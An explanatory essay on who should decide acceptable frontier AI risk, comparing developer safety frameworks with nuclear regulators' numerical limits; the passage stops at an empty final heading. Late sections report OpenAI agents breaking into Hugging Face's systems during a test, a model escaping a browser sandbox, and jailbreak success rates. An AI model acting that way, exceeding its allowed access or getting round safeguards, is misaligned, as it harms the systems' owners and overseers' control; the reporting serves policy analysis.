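# Who should decide how much AI risk is acceptable: companies, their boards or public institutions

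## What setting an acceptable risk involves, and who could do it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. These models may help criminals break into computer networks or terrorists obtain a biological weapon, and some researchers fear that future models will escape human control. The companies that train the models, here called developers, cannot release anything without some risk of such harm, so somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Developers now mostly decide this themselves, under published policies known as safety frameworks, and most of the people who would suffer from a wrong decision have no part in making it.

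In other dangerous industries, regulators often set the acceptable risk instead of companies. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, set the limit for catastrophic failures of an airliner at less than one per billion flight-hours. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) converts this to one failure in about 114,000 years of continuous flying by a single plane.

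### Estimating, judging and enforcing

Setting an acceptable risk involves three tasks. The first is to estimate how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, which is technical work. The second is to judge whether that risk is too high. This is a choice about values, since no measurement can settle how many deaths a useful product is worth. The third, which requires legal or other power, is to enforce that judgement, if necessary against a company that wants to go ahead.

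In 1983, a committee of the US National Research Council distinguished estimates of risk from judgements about it in a study of how federal agencies handled cancer-causing chemicals. The National Academies' *The Nature of Risk Assessment*, a chapter of the committee's report, calls the estimate "risk assessment" and the choice among regulatory responses "risk management". It says the choice "necessarily requires the use of value judgments" about acceptable risk and reasonable cost. The US Environmental Protection Agency adopted the distinction the following year, according to EPA (2015). Harold Davis had already made a similar point in AIP's *Public safety*, a 1976 editorial in the magazine *Physics Today*. He drew on William Lowrance's book *Of Acceptable Risk* to argue that scientists can only estimate risks, and that the public or its representatives must decide whether to accept them.

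Public authorities have set very different limits for the same harm, which shows how much room there is for judgement. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a survey of limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. The acceptable probability varied by a factor of 100,000 depending on the industry and the country, from one in a million per year to one in 100 billion per year.

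Estimating the risk also involves judgement, as the 1983 committee acknowledged. Its example was the testing of chemicals on animals. The largest study on record used 24,000 animals and could measure only the dose that raised tumour rates by 1%, while agencies worried about risks between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000. To estimate risks that small, an assessor has to extend a curve below the range of the data. Several curves fitted the data about equally well but gave very different answers at low doses. Assessors could rule out some curves on biological grounds, but not all, so whoever picked the curve had already made part of the decision. The problem is worse for frontier AI because it has far less data than toxicology had.

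### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A risk threshold, such as the aviation figure, is a stated limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, above which an activity should not go ahead. For AI, Campos and colleagues illustrate the idea with a maximum 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. A capability threshold is a level of model ability that triggers safeguards or a halt, such as the ability to give working instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. It stands in for a risk threshold.

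Developers mostly use capability thresholds as a stand-in for risk. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as developers whose frameworks define such thresholds, and Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, describe the approach as the prevailing practice. Capabilities are easier to measure than risk, because a developer can give a model a set of tasks and see which it completes. To estimate the risk, the developer would also have to know how many people want to misuse the model, how skilled they are, what other obstacles they face and how well society has prepared. Regulators have sometimes used the amount of computation used in training, which is even easier to measure but less closely tied to harm. Koessler and colleagues would use that figure only as a first filter, to pick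 out models that deserve a closer look.

A capability threshold marks the point at which a harm becomes possible, but it tends to leave out how probable that harm is. Koessler and colleagues point out that this can make a threshold too strict, because a model may be able to help with an attack that nobody can carry out. A threshold can also be too lax. Ziosi and colleagues describe how developers increasingly assess how much risk a new model adds to existing risk, and each picks its own baseline: human performance, an earlier state of the world, its own last model or a competitor's. If every developer compares its model with the others' latest release, each increase looks small while the total risk grows. Few frameworks add the different risks together, so a model might pass every separate test without anyone having judged its combined risk.

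Limits of either kind can bear on four decisions:

- whether to begin or continue a large training run;
- whether to let the company's own staff and systems use the finished model;
- whether to release it, and to whom;
- whether to withdraw it once it is out.

Release gets most of the attention, but developers often use their most advanced systems internally first, and Ziosi and colleagues note that outsiders know far less about how developers decide on internal use than about how they decide on release. A developer can also release a model gradually or only to selected users. *MAIAM* criticizes existing thresholds for settling what a developer must do as capability rises while leaving largely open who downstream may obtain that capability. Withdrawal works only while the developer runs the model on its own computers. Once it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the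 trained system), other people hold copies that it cannot recall.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a release would earn a developer $1bn but has some chance of leading to a disaster that costs the world $1tn. After such a disaster, lawsuits and lost business could cost the developer at most everything it has, say $100bn.

If *p* is the probability of disaster, the developer gains on average $1bn minus *p* times $100bn, which is positive as long as *p* is below 1%. If the release is worth $3bn to society as a whole, including the developer's profit, society gains on average $3bn minus *p* times $1tn, which is positive only if *p* is below 0.3%. When *p* is between 0.3% and 1%, a developer that cares only about its own balance sheet will therefore release a model that makes society worse off on average.

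The developer can also be too cautious. Suppose the release is worth $20bn to society, for example because it speeds up medical research, but the developer can charge for only a small part of that benefit. Society's break-even risk is then 2%, but the developer still stops at 1%, so it is too cautious when the risk is between 1% and 2%.

| Chance of disaster | Developer's average gain | Society's, if the release is worth $3bn | Society's, if it is worth $20bn |
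|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | +$0.8bn | +$1bn | +$18bn |
| 0.5% | +$0.5bn | −$2bn | +$15bn |
| 1.5% | −$0.5bn | −$12bn | +$5bn |
| 2.5% | −$1.5bn | −$22bn | −$5bn |

Whether a developer takes too much or too little risk depends on how its share of the benefit compares with its share of the harm. If it bears a tenth of the harm, it takes too much risk when it collects a third of the benefit and too little when it collects a twentieth. The company and the public would agree on the limit only if the two shares happened to match.

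Lawyers call a company that cannot pay for all the harm it does "judgment-proof". *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examines whether frontier AI companies are judgment-proof, using about $20bn in damages as a practical test because insurers could feasibly cover most or all of that. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes compulsory insurance and a legal cap on liability well above what developers could pay from their own funds. That would narrow the gap but not close it. If the developer in the example had to pay the full $1tn, it would accept a risk of at most 0.1%, which is below society's limit even in the $3bn case, because it would bear all of the harm and collect only part of the benefit.

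*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) lists four factors that determine whether lawsuits or regulation control a danger better: who knows more about the activity, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. If the victims in the example had only an even chance of collecting, the developer's break-even would double to 2%. In the model in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), neither lawsuits nor regulation brings risk down to the right level, because companies avoid paying for some of the harm and the regulator knows too little about the risk.

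The example leaves out a lot. It puts a money value on lives and treats a 1% chance of losing $1tn as no worse than a certain loss of $10bn, whereas some regulators give large accidents more weight. It also adds everyone's gains and losses into one sum, which ignores that the people who profit may not be the people who die, and perhaps live in different countries. Finally, it assumes that everyone knows *p*.

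### Who could decide

Four groups could decide how much risk is acceptable. The company's management could decide, which is roughly what happens now. Its board could decide instead, or overrule management. Competing developers could agree on a limit together. Finally, the decision could rest with public institutions, namely legislatures, regulators and courts.

A board of directors is a small group, normally elected by the shareholders, that appoints and can dismiss the chief executive and approves the company's largest decisions. Directors owe the corporation and its shareholders a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty of care and loyalty. The duty of loyalty includes oversight, so directors must make a good-faith effort to have a system that informs them of serious risks, and must act on its warnings. Directors of an ordinary company do not owe these duties to the public. A public benefit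 corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against the interests of people its conduct affects and a public purpose stated in its charter.

Five tests help to compare the candidates.

1. Say. Do the people exposed to the risk, or representatives whom they can remove, have a part in choosing the limit?
2. Knowledge. Can the decision-maker tell how dangerous a model is?
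3. Incentives. Does the decision-maker lose when the public loses, and gain when the public gains?
4. Power to stop. Can it halt training, use or release when the people who profit want to continue?
5. Answerability. Who has to account for a wrong decision, and can anyone sue, punish or replace them?

Management is well informed and has full power to stop. But its incentives are flawed, as the worked example shows, and the public has no say unless the company asks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a zero for how it set its risk tolerance, because it found no evidence that the developer had consulted the public or sought regulators' views on acceptable risk.

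Campos and colleagues want the board to oversee management's risk decisions, and they want an audit function independent enough to challenge them. But the board of an ordinary company protects the same finances as the managers do, so in the example it would also stop at 1%.

Competitors acting together could remove a pressure that no single company can remove alone, the fear that a rival will release first. Koessler and colleagues describe how that fear can distort risk estimates. If each developer counts its competitors' expected models as part of the background risk, each can justify recklessness by pointing to the others. But antitrust law exists to prevent the sort of agreement in which competitors hold back products, and such an agreement would give the public no more say than before.

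Public institutions have the best claim to give people a say in the decision, at least within their own borders. A national regulator answers to one country's voters, but a model sold worldwide can do harm anywhere. Public institutions can stop a company only to the extent that the legislature has given them the power, and they are weakest in their knowledge of AI systems.

### The case for regulators, and the difficulty of measuring

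Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, conclude that regulators are the "most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds". They argue that regulators also have better incentives than companies, especially where a company's activity harms people outside the company who have no say in its decisions. Campos and colleagues agree that, in principle, regulators should set the thresholds through democratic processes. Both groups ask developers to set explicit limits in the meantime, because a developer that releases a model has accepted some level of risk, whether or not it wrote that level down. Setting a limit beforehand also makes it harder for a company to see an estimate it dislikes and then decide that the risk was acceptable.

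The argument about incentives is older than frontier AI. Norwegian petroleum regulations require each offshore operator to write its own criteria for acceptable risk, on the principle that the operator is fully responsible for controlling its hazards. In *Why risk acceptance criteria need to be defined by the authorities*, Abrahamsen and Aven (2012) analysed that arrangement with expected utility theory, the standard economic account of choice under uncertainty, and found that limits written by the industry would not in general serve society as a whole. Norway is still debating the arrangement. *A practical approach to the use of risk acceptance criteria*, a report for the country's offshore safety regulator, Havtil, sets out four approaches that range up to extended regulatory requirements.

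Some specialists would do without fixed limits. Aven and Vinnem (2004) proposed managing offshore risk by asking which safety measures are worth their expense and other drawbacks. This is close to the British rule that a company must reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. This approach avoids false precision and keeps companies under pressure to improve even after they would have met a fixed limit. But somebody still has to decide what is reasonable, and a company that decides this for itself has the same incentives as before.

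Koessler and colleagues advise against relying on risk thresholds for now, because they consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable to settle a decision on their own. They would instead use a risk threshold to inform, but not dictate, the choice of a capability threshold. A regulator or developer first states how much harm is too much. Analysts then trace how a model could cause that harm and work out the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, and the developer tests against it. The developer could also be required to notify its board or the regulator, which might hold a veto, if a risk estimate came out above the limit.

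The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are developers, is more doubtful about numbers. Its *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) grants that risk thresholds are the most directly linked to harm in society and that they work in aviation. But aviation regulators had accident data and a good understanding of how aircraft fail. AI has little history, may fail in ways nobody has seen, and can cause harm through interactions with people and institutions that are hard to model. The same model can also be used for good or bad purposes. The Forum therefore regards capability thresholds as an effective compromise. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adds that a developer may not know what its model does after release, especially if anyone can download it.

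These are good reasons to distrust a precise number, and Koessler and colleagues accept most of them. But they are about estimating risk, and they apply equally to a developer's number and a regulator's. The Forum calls for all the parties involved in developing and using AI to discuss how much risk is acceptable, and does not claim that decision for its members.

The Forum's objection does weaken the case for regulators when it comes to knowledge. If nobody can measure the risk directly, the decision falls in practice to whoever designs and runs the capability tests, usually the developer. Regulators hold some of the missing information, such as intelligence on hostile groups, but they don't know the model as well as the company does. A strict limit would also give a developer an incentive to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, which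 may mean making their own, or require outside assessors. They would also let a developer divide an estimate among assessors. One might judge only how much a model helps an attacker acquire a pathogen, and another only how much it helps the attacker release it. This would make it harder for any one assessor to manipulate the overall estimate.

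## Nuclear power: a risk limit set by public regulators

Nuclear regulators in the United States and Britain had to decide how much risk was acceptable long before AI developers did, and both eventually published a number. In 1954 the US Congress required that nuclear reactors give the public "adequate protection", but left the Atomic Energy Commission, whose safety work later passed to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), to define the phrase. For two decades regulators relied on engineering rules. They made pessimistic assumptions about a list of possible accidents and required several layers of protection against them. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, nobody calculated the remaining risk because no method for doing so existed until a government study in 1975.

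### How the NRC reached its safety goals

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Within two months the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of technical experts that advises the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), recommended that the NRC consider numerical safety goals. A presidential commission on the accident also urged the NRC to explain what it was trying to achieve.

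The advisory committee proposed a trial set of goals in 1980, basing some of the numbers on comparisons with coal. Pollution from a coal-fired plant would kill an estimated 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, somewhat more electricity than a large reactor produces in a year. The committee proposed that a nuclear plant should cause at most 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same amount of electricity and aim for fewer than two. It also gave extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once.

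The industry proposed its own limits. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, suggested a limit of 1 in 100,000 per year on the risk of death for the most exposed neighbour. Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research body, suggested an upper bound of about 1 in 10,000. He argued that owners would often want more safety than the public demanded, because they wanted to protect an expensive plant. But he thought the NRC would have to require features that protect the public and not the plant, such as the containment building and a remote site.

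In 1981 the NRC held two workshops with people from industry, public interest groups and universities. It published draft goals for public comment in 1982, revised them in 1983 and then began a two-year trial, during which it did not use the goals to license plants and nobody could contest them in its hearings. The staff compared some past decisions with the goals and found them generally consistent, although the result depended on how they applied the goals and treated uncertainty. The commissioners, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms, adopted the final version in August 1986 without a public vote.

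### From 0.1% to a figure per year

The final policy contains two numerical objectives. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. For people within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

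To turn these into yearly figures, analysts start from background death rates. In round numbers, 5 in 10,000 Americans die in accidents each year and 2 in 1,000 die of cancer:

- prompt death: 0.0005 × 0.001 = 0.0000005, or 1 in 2 million per year;
- cancer: 0.002 × 0.001 = 0.000002, or 1 in 500,000 per year.

If 1,000 people lived within a mile of a plant, the first objective would allow an average of one prompt death every 2,000 years.

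The commissioners set the 0.1% by judgement rather than calculation. They thought it low enough that people living near a plant would have no special reason to worry, and added that a somewhat higher figure would not necessarily be a significant risk. The trade association's limit was about four times the two objectives combined, and Starr's upper bound was about 40 times, although the proposals did not all measure the same person's risk. For a large-scale core melt, the trade association, the advisory committee and the NRC's drafts all used 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. The industry's limits therefore allowed more risk to neighbours than the NRC's, but no more risk of an accident that would also destroy the owner's plant. This is what one would expect from the industry's incentives, though a couple of proposals are weak evidence.

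The objectives are goals and do not bind anyone directly. Travers (2001) told the commissioners in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* that the policy was not a regulation, but that it influenced the guidelines for deciding whether existing plants needed improvements. According to NRC (1998), the commissioners instructed their staff in 1990 to treat the goals as the definition of "how safe is safe enough". An operator still gets and keeps its licence by complying with the NRC's detailed regulations, and the power to stop a plant comes from that licence.

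### Britain's two limits

Britain's numbers for tolerable risk came out of a public inquiry into a proposed reactor, Sizewell B. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, recommended in 1986 that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), then the nuclear regulator, publish guidelines on tolerable risk so that the public, experts and Parliament could respond. HSE did so in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which it revised in 1992 after public comment and a second inquiry, into a reactor at Hinkley Point.

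HSE started from the highest risk of death that large groups of British workers ordinarily accepted, which was about 1 in 1,000 per year outside a few exceptional occupations such as diving. It decided that any large industrial plant should expose members of the public to at most a tenth of that, 1 in 10,000, which happened to equal the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. It judged a risk of 1 in a million, about the same as the chance of being electrocuted at home, to be "broadly acceptable", because people do not change their behaviour over risks of that size.

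These figures are one person's chance of dying in a year, not the chance of an accident. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has since taken over HSE's nuclear work, and its draft *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) confirms the unit and keeps both values.

Between the two limits, a risk is tolerable only if the company has reduced it "as low as reasonably practicable". British courts have long read this to mean that a company must take a precaution unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. An owner who has turned down a cheap improvement may therefore be breaking the law even if the plant's risk is 1 in 50,000, which is below the upper limit. HSE chose the word "tolerable" because people put up with such a risk for the benefits and expect the company to keep reducing it.

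| One person's risk of death per year | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | British limit for a member of the public; anything higher is unacceptable |
| 1 in 100,000 | British benchmark for new nuclear stations, from 1992 |
| 1 in 500,000 | US goal for cancer deaths caused by a plant |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | British "broadly acceptable" level |
| 1 in 2,000,000 | US goal for prompt deaths from a reactor accident |

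As in the United States, the numbers are not legally binding. The law imposes the duty to reduce risk, and inspectors use the numbers to decide where to look and when to consider enforcement. An old plant above the upper limit may keep running if its owner shows that no practicable improvement is available in the short term and has a plan to reduce the risk. Otherwise, inspectors consider shutting it down.

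Governments can loosen public risk limits as well as tighten them, but they have to do so openly. Both countries are now reconsidering how far to reduce risks that are already below the limit. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), written for the British prime minister, blamed risk aversion for part of the industry's high costs and delays. ONR (2026) has since proposed that inspectors stop seeking improvements once a risk falls below the lower level. It would also raise the corresponding level for radiation doses to people outside a site in normal operation from 0.02 to 0.1 millisieverts a year. It intends to revise the risk framework again when a government panel on tolerability reports. In the United States, the NRC plans to drop its requirement to keep radiation "as low as reasonably achievable", Zhang (2026) reported in *NRC Affirms Science Behind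 Radiation Standards*. An executive order had criticized the existing approach.

### The industry's own inspectors

American reactor operators also responded to Three Mile Island by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979. Every US company that runs a commercial reactor belongs to it. INPO checks how well companies run their plants, but it does not decide how much risk is acceptable.

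Roughly every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant to compare how people work with its standards. The team includes staff on loan from other companies' plants, who can recognize a badly run control room. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (the best) to 5 and reports to the company's chief executive. The chief executives also learn how their plants compare at a private annual meeting, which embarrasses those at the bottom. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires INPO membership and considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

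In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees concluded that INPO had greatly improved safety. His explanation, reflected in the title, was that each company had a strong reason to care about the worst operator in the country. Only one operator had the accident at Three Mile Island, but all of them faced new rules and a frightened public afterward, and another accident might have ended the industry. Federal law also makes reactor owners share the bill when the damage from an accident exceeds the insurance on the plant responsible.

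Peer pressure alone was not enough. INPO had criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting its owner to fix the problems. In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company a damning assessment of its management, and its top executives soon left. Rees concluded from cases like this that INPO's influence depended on the NRC's power to close plants, which INPO lacked.

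It is hard to say how much of the improvement was due to INPO, since the NRC was tightening its own requirements during the same years. The industry was also unusually well suited to this arrangement because most utilities at the time had a regional monopoly, so a company could help another run its reactor better without losing customers to it.

### Criticisms of the nuclear system

INPO keeps its plant evaluations and ratings confidential because it believes people will speak more frankly to inspectors if their comments stay private. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to withhold reports that INPO had given it voluntarily. Confidentiality may well make inspections more useful, but it means that people who live near a plant cannot find out its rating or hold anyone to account for a bad one.

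The NRC has had critics on both sides. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, accused it of favouring the industry and pointed to "high priority" safety issues that had stayed open for nearly 20 years. In 2002 workers found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor lid at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The NRC had let the owner postpone an inspection, and its inspector general concluded that it had done so in large part to spare the company expense. A public regulator has better incentives than a company, but the company's concerns can still influence its decisions.

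The limits also came late. About 100 US reactors were already running when the NRC adopted its goals, so the NRC could not realistically choose a number that most of them would fail. Something similar happened in Britain. Michael Barnes, the inspector at the Hinkley Point inquiry, proposed a limit of 1 in 100,000 per year. HSE adopted that figure only for new nuclear stations, partly because those stations could achieve it, and kept 1 in 10,000 as the limit for industry in general.

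The most serious criticism is that nobody can measure such small risks directly. Engineers break an accident into steps and multiply the probabilities. In HSE's simplified example, the pumps that feed water to the boilers fail once in 100 years, and the shutdown system fails once in 100,000 times that it is needed. The chance of both failing is 1 in 10 million per year, but only if the two failures are independent. If one event, such as a flood or a loss of electricity, can disable both systems, the true risk may be far higher. Analysts look for such common causes but can miss some, and human error is even harder to quantify.

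HSE warned readers not to take a calculated risk of 1 in a million literally, and NRC's history records similar warnings from the advisory committee. The accident record is another reason for caution. At least five commercial reactors have suffered major core melts (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three at Fukushima) in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide, or about one in 4,000, compared with the 1 in 10,000 in the NRC's drafts. The comparison is crude, since most of those reactors were outside the United States and had different designs. Still, the three at Fukushima melted because one tsunami knocked out their power, and simply multiplying the probabilities of separate failures leaves out common causes like this.

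### What transfers to AI

The nuclear cases show that a public body can decide how much risk is too much before anyone can measure the risk well. The NRC compared nuclear risk with dangers people already lived with, published drafts of its safety goals, and tested the goals before relying on them. An AI regulator could do the same, and could also copy the British approach, which sets an upper limit on risk and requires continued reductions below it.

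The numbers would transfer badly to AI, because a reactor mainly endangers people who live near it, while the risk from an AI model is not confined to one area. A limit of 1 in 2 million per person per year allows very few deaths among the people within a mile of a plant. Applied to all 340 million Americans, it would allow an average of 170 deaths a year. It would also allow a 1 in 2 million chance each year of killing everyone in the country at once. Britain has a separate measure for accidents that kill 100 or more people, with an upper limit of 1 in 100,000 per year, but it treats 100 deaths and 100 million deaths alike. A limit for AI would have to take account of the size of the disaster.

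The NRC's 1983 safety goals also left out sabotage and the theft of nuclear material, because the agency had no basis for measuring those risks. It relied on security requirements instead. Misuse by criminals and terrorists is among the main dangers of AI, so an AI regulator that likewise excluded misuse from its risk limit would leave out much of the risk it was meant to control.

An industry inspectorate like INPO seems easier to copy, at least in part. A disaster caused by one AI developer would probably bring new rules and public anger down on the others, so, like nuclear operators, each has some stake in the others' safety. But AI developers compete for the same customers, and a company might not want a rival's engineers watching its staff at work. Cooperation among them also raises antitrust questions that utilities with regional monopolies mostly did not face. INPO was also backed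 by the NRC, which could close any nuclear plant in the country. US AI developers need no comparable federal licence to train or run a model.

The biggest difference between nuclear power and AI is how well anyone can estimate the risk. Reactor analysts, like aviation regulators, have failure data, because industry has used thousands of pumps and valves for decades. A frontier model has no separate parts with known failure rates, and developers replace their models so often that there is little time to build a record of any one. Some researchers have adapted nuclear and aviation methods to AI, but Ziosi and colleagues find no stable scientific consensus on how to manage AI risks. An analyst can diagram the steps from a model's answer to a terrorist attack, but would have to guess most of the probabilities.

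Nuclear regulators faced a milder form of this problem when plants began using computers in control rooms. HSE found that engineers could not test a program on every possible combination of inputs. In 1992 it concluded that no one could justifiably claim a failure rate for safety software below one in 10,000 demands, which was ten times the rate in its example of a shutdown system. It therefore limited how much safety could depend on software and required a simpler backup system that did not use a computer.

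## Anthropic and OpenAI: developers that write and change their own limits

No public body has given AI developers a limit like those the NRC and HSE wrote for reactors. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, developers promised to set their own. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and others joined later, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

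At the 2024 Seoul summit, each company promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds at which a model's risks would be "intolerable" unless the company reduced them. The Star's *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit* (2024) quotes the strongest promise, to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep risks below the thresholds. But each company decides for itself which risks are intolerable, as the law firm Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* explains. At the same summit, 27 countries agreed to develop shared thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul*, but two years later developers were still using their own.

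### How a safety framework works

Anthropic and OpenAI had both published frameworks before the summit. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). It covers only "severe harm", defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets no maximum probability for such harm, so it has capability thresholds but no risk threshold.

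Each kind of ability has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it makes an existing danger significantly worse, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. It reaches "Critical" if it creates a new kind of danger, for example by enabling an expert to develop a novel pathogen as dangerous as the worst known ones.

OpenAI's staff first test a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, because an attacker might find a way around the refusals. They may add slower checks, such as laboratory studies or attempts by outside experts to misuse the model. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, then uses the results to judge whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, staff list the ways the harm could happen and match each with safeguards. They might train the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor how people use it, or limit some functions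 to trusted customers. The committee then advises on whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

The final decision belongs to OpenAI's chief executive or a designee. That person also appoints the committee's members and can decide without consulting them. A committee of the board oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. Changes to the framework go through the same process, so the person who decides whether a model is within the limit can also change the limit. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* separately addresses legal requirements such as the EU's, and it leaves OpenAI free to define its own approach in the *Preparedness Framework*.

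Under the policy Anthropic had in force until February 2026, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether to go ahead with a model. The board approved changes to the policy after consulting a trust that Anthropic had set up to protect its public mission. This separated the power to approve models from the power to change the policy better than OpenAI's arrangement does, but neither company needs an outsider's approval to release a model.

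Outsiders also cannot easily tell how well a company staffs the process. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted models into "AI Safety Levels" and listed the protections each level required. If Anthropic could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level, it had to pause development and release, according to the Centre for the Governance of AI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. For example, if the next model seemed likely to help people make biological weapons and Anthropic could not yet stop criminals from stealing it, Anthropic had to delay training it.

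Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead relies on a Frontier Safety Roadmap of planned safety work and on published Risk Reports, with rules for outside review. It also has a chapter of recommendations for the whole industry and an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

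Anthropic's main reason is that no developer can control the total risk alone, so it calls safety "a collective action problem". If Anthropic stopped and its competitors did not, the world might not be much safer, and the most careful company would have dropped out.

A pause by one developer can reduce the total risk even if its competitors continue, which weakens the argument that pausing alone achieves nothing. Suppose three developers are each about to release a model with a 0.5% chance of causing a disaster. The chance that at least one model does so is about 1.5%. If one developer stops, the chance falls by a third, to about 1%. For the pause to achieve nothing, the other two would have to become more dangerous as a result, perhaps by taking over the third company's customers and research staff. That could happen, but the company making this prediction about its competitors profits from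 continuing.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected it to upset people who thought the company had bound itself. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. This is a fair answer to the charge that Anthropic broke a promise, but it also means that the pledge was never as firm as it sounded. A limit that a company can loosen because of its competitors would not much reassure the people exposed to the risk.

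Critics also worry that when one developer adopts weaker conditions, the rest come under pressure to do the same, as Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) argue in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*.

Anthropic released four new versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* between February and July 2026, as many as in the previous 29 months, according to the changelog in version 3.4 (2026). Frequent revision may be sensible when the technology changes quickly, but it means outsiders have to keep checking which commitments still apply.

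The newsletter Transformer titled its report on version 3.0 *The end of voluntary pauses*, which proved premature. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic later delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident. A developer can evidently pause without having promised to, but in February the public lost a stated condition under which it could expect a pause and complain if none came.

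### Astra reaches OpenAI's highest threshold

OpenAI loosened its policy in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model rated above "medium" risk. The new version allowed it to release models rated High if they had adequate safeguards. It also allowed OpenAI to lower its safeguards if another developer released a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm the release, conclude that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. It also promised to stay more protective than the other developer. The old policy rated models with their safeguards in place, so the two versions are hard to compare, but the new one left more to judgement.

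Under the new version, a model would reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity if it could find and exploit zero-days (previously unknown flaws) in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it could devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the new version, described this threshold as "extremely high", but OpenAI had a model that met it less than 17 months later.

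In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says that Astra, which it was still developing, was not involved. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), its staff tested Astra for several days soon afterwards and concluded on the night of 6 August that they could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. The company announced this the next day. It tightened security and paused Astra work that did not yet meet the new requirements.

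OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra had crossed the threshold. In tests by experts, Astra had broken out of a well-protected web browser and run commands on the computer underneath. It had also combined several flaws in an operating system to gain full control from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI nevertheless concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its safeguards were good enough for release. In a test of attempts to get around its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in 12 still succeeded against the model itself, so OpenAI also relied on separate filters and monitoring.

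OpenAI began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later, and announced in its *Safety overview* (2026) that this was the first Critical model the company had released. At first, only a small group of testers could use the most advanced cyber functions, with wider access for defensive work to follow. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might also mistakenly slow or stop ordinary customers' legitimate tasks, even ones unrelated to cybersecurity.

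### Whether OpenAI followed its framework

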